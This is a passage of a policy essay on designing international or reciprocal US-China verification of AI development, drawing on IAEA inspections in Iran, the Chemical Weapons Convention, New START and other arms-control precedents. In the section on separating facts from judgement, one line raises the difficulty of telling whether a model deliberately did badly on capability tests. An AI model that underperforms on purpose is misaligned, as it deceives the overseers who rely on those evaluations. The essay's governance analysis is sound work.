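Who would lead the agency is also in dispute. In May 2026 OpenAI backed a US-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). China had proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, treats the IAEA as one of four possible models for it. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) want an agency so that a few companies or powerful states do not decide AI's future. Either rival would find it hard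 to admit inspectors from an agency led by the other.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any AI arms control agreement, starting from AI's potential to make a state much more powerful. Supporters usually want an agreement because of that same potential, so the two sides differ mainly over whether a rival could be made to comply with one.

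### The US-China talks

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to inspect each other. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which were nearly identical, though the American one used President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

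Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two countries still disagreed about AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

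None of these commitments requires verification by anyone else. The incident channel depends on each government reporting its own accidents, and a promise about military decisions would be very hard to check from outside. But the IAEA's work for the JCPOA also started small, with two years under the interim deal. If the two governments used the channel to notify each other of large training runs, inspectors would later have declarations to check.

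### When the powers are the ones inspected

The comparison with Iran is weakest on who gets inspected. In 2015 the six powers arranged inspections in a weaker state and accepted no new inspections at home. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) describes the IAEA's inspections as a check on states without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would require the United States and China to open their own data centres. The nuclear-armed powers have opened valuable sites before, but mostly to each other.

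| Arrangement | Inspectors | What the powers opened |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary safeguards | IAEA | Civilian nuclear facilities of their own choosing |
| Trilateral Initiative | IAEA | Surplus weapons material, on paper only |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International body in The Hague | Chemical plants, and stockpiles they had agreed to destroy |
| US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties | Each other | Missile bases and factories, including weapons still in service |

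President Lyndon Johnson offered voluntary safeguards on American nuclear facilities in December 1967, during the NPT negotiations, as a gesture of fairness to West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries, which feared that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. The US agreement excludes facilities of direct significance to national security and lets the government remove facilities from the list. The IAEA inspects only a few of those on offer. If AI powers copied this arrangement, each could offer some commercial data centres and keep the important ones closed. Inspectors would get useful practice, but the powers would learn little about each other.

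The Trilateral Initiative came closer to what AI powers would need. The United States, Russia and the IAEA started it in September 1996 to work out how the agency could verify plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. Some of this material was still bomb parts, whose design was secret. Specialists therefore developed an "information barrier", a sealed system that took detailed measurements but showed inspectors only whether an object had passed. For plutonium, the system would test whether the object contained any, whether that plutonium was weapons grade, and whether its mass was above an agreed minimum.

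In September 2002 the three parties declared the work complete. They had demonstrated the equipment and drafted a model agreement, but neither country ever concluded one with the agency. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, the presidents when the work began, had left office, and no treaty obliged their successors to continue. The technical result is encouraging for AI verification, because inspectors would also need a device that gives a yes or no without revealing a model. The political outcome is discouraging, because even material that both countries had declared surplus never came under this kind of inspection, whereas frontier models are still in use by their developers.

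The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for equal treatment. The United States, Russia and China all accept inspectors from its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The United States and Russia destroyed their large declared stockpiles under OPCW supervision, but they had already decided to give those weapons up. Wasil also points out that no official OPCW investigation followed when the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

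An AI power would also need a reason to let inspectors in. Iran accepted them in exchange for sanctions relief, whereas two AI powers would mostly be trading inspections for inspections. Daley thinks this trade could appeal to both if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A state that expected its lead to be decisive would gain little from giving its rival warning. UN sanctions hurt Iran, but threatening the United States or China with them would be much less credible, so the main penalty for cheating would probably be that the other side stopped complying. This last point is an inference from the two countries' size and Security Council seats.

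### Design questions from the Iranian case

If the two powers did want an inspectorate, they would face many of the same choices as the JCPOA's negotiators. Unless a source is named, the arguments about these choices are inferences from what happened in Iran.

#### A mandate that outlives one party's exit

The IAEA's work in Iran did not depend on American participation, and its oldest authority there came from a treaty separate from the nuclear deal. An AI agency could have a similar legal basis if each power signed its own inspection agreement, which would remain in force even if the main deal collapsed.

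The United States had no inspected sites under the JCPOA, so its departure did not reduce what inspectors could see. If it left an AI agreement, inspectors might lose access to half of the data centres they had been inspecting, and China would be unlikely to accept continued inspection alone. Requiring notice before withdrawal is more realistic than a permanent duty to accept inspections. States can leave the NPT on three months' notice, which is about as long as 30,000 H100 chips would need for a training run of 10^26 operations. If inspections continued during those months, the other power would have time to prepare. A government could still expel the inspectors on the first day, but that would clearly warn its rival.

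#### Who holds the monitoring data

From February 2021 Iran kept the IAEA's camera recordings and said it would release them only if the deal was revived. The agency never got a complete record. An AI agreement should therefore require monitoring data to leave the inspected country at short, regular intervals.

Governments would object that detailed logs from a data centre could expose commercial and military secrets. They could keep the logs at home and send the agency only a digital fingerprint of each file. If inspectors later received the logs, they could use the fingerprints to check whether the files were the originals. The fingerprints could not replace logs that the state had deleted, just as they could not have replaced the missing recording from the workshop at Karaj.

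Storing encrypted copies in a third country would protect against deletion. The two powers could each hold part of the key, so that neither could read the copies alone. But the inspected state could then block their use by withholding its part, much as Iran did with the recordings, even if the agency held the other part instead of the rival power. The agency needs to read at least some data, such as power use and chip counts, without anyone's permission. The powers could reserve the split key for the most sensitive logs.

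#### A deadline and a voting rule

The JCPOA allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access. In that time, a developer with 100,000 H100 chips could complete about five sixths of a 10^26-operation run. It could delete files or copy a model elsewhere within hours. Brundage warns that the AI equivalent of breakout time might be hours or less for some dangerous steps, though nobody knows yet. Removing thousands of chips from a building takes longer and is easier to notice. An agreement could therefore allow a few days to arrange a visit to count chips but require the operator to preserve its logs as soon as inspectors ask.

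The voting rule is harder to design. The JCPOA required five votes however many members remained, so after the American exit the Europeans and the EU were one short, with four of the seven remaining votes. A majority rule would have given them enough votes, but it makes no sense for two rivals. If both had to approve a visit, the inspected state could always refuse, and if either could order one, it could use inspections to harass or spy on the other.

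Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another without an approving vote. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council vote to stop it within 12 hours. No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states avoid accusing a violator with a powerful patron, and propose that abnormal computing data should trigger inspections automatically.

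Automatic triggers would work only if false alarms were rare. If an agency monitored 1,000 data centres and each caused one false alarm every 100 days, inspectors would make 3,650 unnecessary visits a year. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year worldwide. The powers could instead give the agency a fixed number of short-notice visits each year that need no justification, as the missile treaties did for their inspectors. Agreeing on the number might be difficult. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which would have required inspections to verify.

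#### Separating facts from judgement

In Iran, the IAEA measured the uranium and the parties decided whether the amount broke the deal. This division of roles helped keep the measurements out of dispute. An AI agency could likewise report the number of chips, the amount of computing used and the test results, and leave the two powers to decide what to do.

AI makes this division harder to maintain. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that a chemical inspector asks whether a substance is present, while an AI inspector might have to ask whether a capability is dangerous. Choosing the tests and deciding whether a model deliberately did badly on them would require judgement. The powers could reduce the problem by agreeing on tests and thresholds in advance. They should also publish any later change to these rules, because the Joint Commission's secret exemptions for Iran gave critics good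 reason to be suspicious.

Brundage raises the more basic difficulty that few people doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". The United States and Israel reportedly disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and inspectors can measure a stockpile much more easily than an intention. Giving inspectors the power to declare a violation would not make intentions easier to measure, and it would give the accused government more reason to attack the agency.

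#### The inspectors' nationality

Iran admitted no American inspectors, and in 2023 it withdrew the accreditation of several experienced inspectors from other countries. The United States and China would probably refuse each other's citizens too. An agreement could let each power reject individual inspectors but require it to keep a minimum number accredited, including some with several years' experience at the sites.

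Excluding Americans and Chinese would leave out many of the people who understand frontier AI best, and the remaining experts would be expensive to hire. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors of other nationalities used the American-designed online enrichment monitor at Natanz, which suggests a partial solution. Specialists from both powers could design and examine the instruments together, and citizens of other countries could make the visits.

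This would work better for counting chips than for investigating something unexpected. An inspector with an approved instrument might not recognise a disguised training run that an experienced AI engineer would notice at once.

#### Funding

The IAEA relied partly on donations for its extra work in Iran, and in September 2025 the pledges it had would fund only four more months. An AI inspectorate would need a more reliable income. If it employed 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, and paid each $500,000 a year, salaries would cost $50 million a year. An annual fee of $50 per chip on a million registered chips would cover that.

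Fees would also make the agency dependent on the companies it inspects and their governments. Either power could stop the payments during a dispute, as a donor can. Mandatory contributions from all member states would spread the risk but would not remove it if the two powers still paid most of the total. The agency would therefore need a reserve large enough to operate for a year or two without one of them. The reserve would only protect it from a shortage of money, and the IAEA lost its access in Iran while it still had funds.

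#### Protecting inspected sites from attack

After the strikes of June 2025, Iran objected that inspection data could guide further attacks. An AI power might refuse to declare its data centres for the same reason, so an AI agreement should forbid attacks, including sabotage and cyberattacks, on declared sites.

India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January, even in years when they were fighting. Each has nuclear weapons to deter the other, as the United States and China do and Iran did not. That makes the promise more credible, though deterrence may be much of the reason it has held.

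A government might exploit the protection from attack by training a forbidden model at a declared site. To prevent this, the promise could apply only while inspectors have access. But a rival could then claim that access had ended to justify an attack, so the agency, not the rival, should determine whether its inspectors had been turned away. In a war, commanders would also be reluctant to spare a data centre that was helping the enemy to fight. The promise would be easiest to keep at sites that did no military work, but governments worry most about the sites that do.

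### Delegated or reciprocal inspection

The United States and China could also inspect each other directly. For 13 years, starting late in the Cold War, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members used institutional inspectors in 47.4% of cases.

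These figures support an agency for a global AI treaty, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue, but count against one for an agreement between two rivals. They show only what governments chose, not how well it worked. Baker found a clean record for the strongest systems of both kinds, so there is little to separate the two approaches on effectiveness.

Reciprocal inspection would probably be faster to set up than a new international agency. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988, the same year the treaty behind the Votkinsk inspections took effect. The OPCW started work in 1997, more than four years after states signed the chemical weapons treaty. The JCPOA's negotiators avoided this delay because the IAEA already existed, but there is no equivalent agency for AI. A government's own inspectors can also report to it the same day. At the Turquzabad warehouse in Tehran,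 about fourteen months passed between Israel's public accusation and the IAEA's report to its Board.

A government is more likely to trust its own inspectors than someone else's. For the same reason, other countries would have little use for an American report that China had cheated, or a Chinese report about the United States. When the IAEA found uranium particles at Turquzabad, governments that distrusted Israel could believe the result. Whether an AI agreement needs this wider trust depends on who has to act on a violation. The two rivals' own findings may be enough if only they would respond, but a neutral finding would be much more useful if they wanted chip-making countries such as the Netherlands to cut off supplies to a violator.

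A neutral agency has less of an advantage over reciprocal inspection in protecting secrets than it first appears. Reciprocal inspection brings the rival's own citizens into the data centre, and some of them may be intelligence officers. An individual neutral inspector is less of a threat, but the agency keeps both powers' secrets in one place, employs staff from many countries and reports to a board of governments. Iran managed to obtain confidential IAEA documents, and the American and Chinese intelligence services would be at least as capable. An information barrier would help with either kind of inspector by limiting what anyone in the room can learn.

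The agency's clearest advantage appears when relations break down. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how inspections ended under New START, the last US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections paused during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia stopped allowing them. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and four months later the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The commission that handled disputes decided by consensus, so it could not overrule either side. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but neither could visit the other to check.

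In Iran, by contrast, the IAEA kept its full access for almost three years after the United States left the deal, and it kept inspecting declared plants for more than four years after Iran cut back the monitoring. This comparison makes delegation look somewhat better than it is, because Iran had a reason to let the inspectors stay: it hoped to recover sanctions relief. A great power without that incentive might expel an agency as quickly as Russia stopped American inspections. But it might hesitate, because expelling the agency would mean breaking with every member and not only with its rival.

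Under either choice, the two powers could still watch each other independently. Of the ten verification methods that Wasil and colleagues list, five need no permission from the inspected state, including satellite images and information from whistleblowers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found promises not to interfere with such methods only in two-party treaties, but they recommend including one in a global AI treaty. Such a promise would help both powers keep monitoring each other if the inspectors had to leave.

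The two approaches can also be combined. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals that had both developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. The IAEA inspects both countries alongside it. Daley's jointly governed secretariat resembles the joint agency. A US-China version could begin with reciprocal visits to count chips, which need no new institution, and add neutral inspectors once an agency had recruited and trained them. Argentina and Brazil had an easier task, because both had recently returned to civilian rule and neither was trying to stay ahead of the other in a technology it considered decisive.
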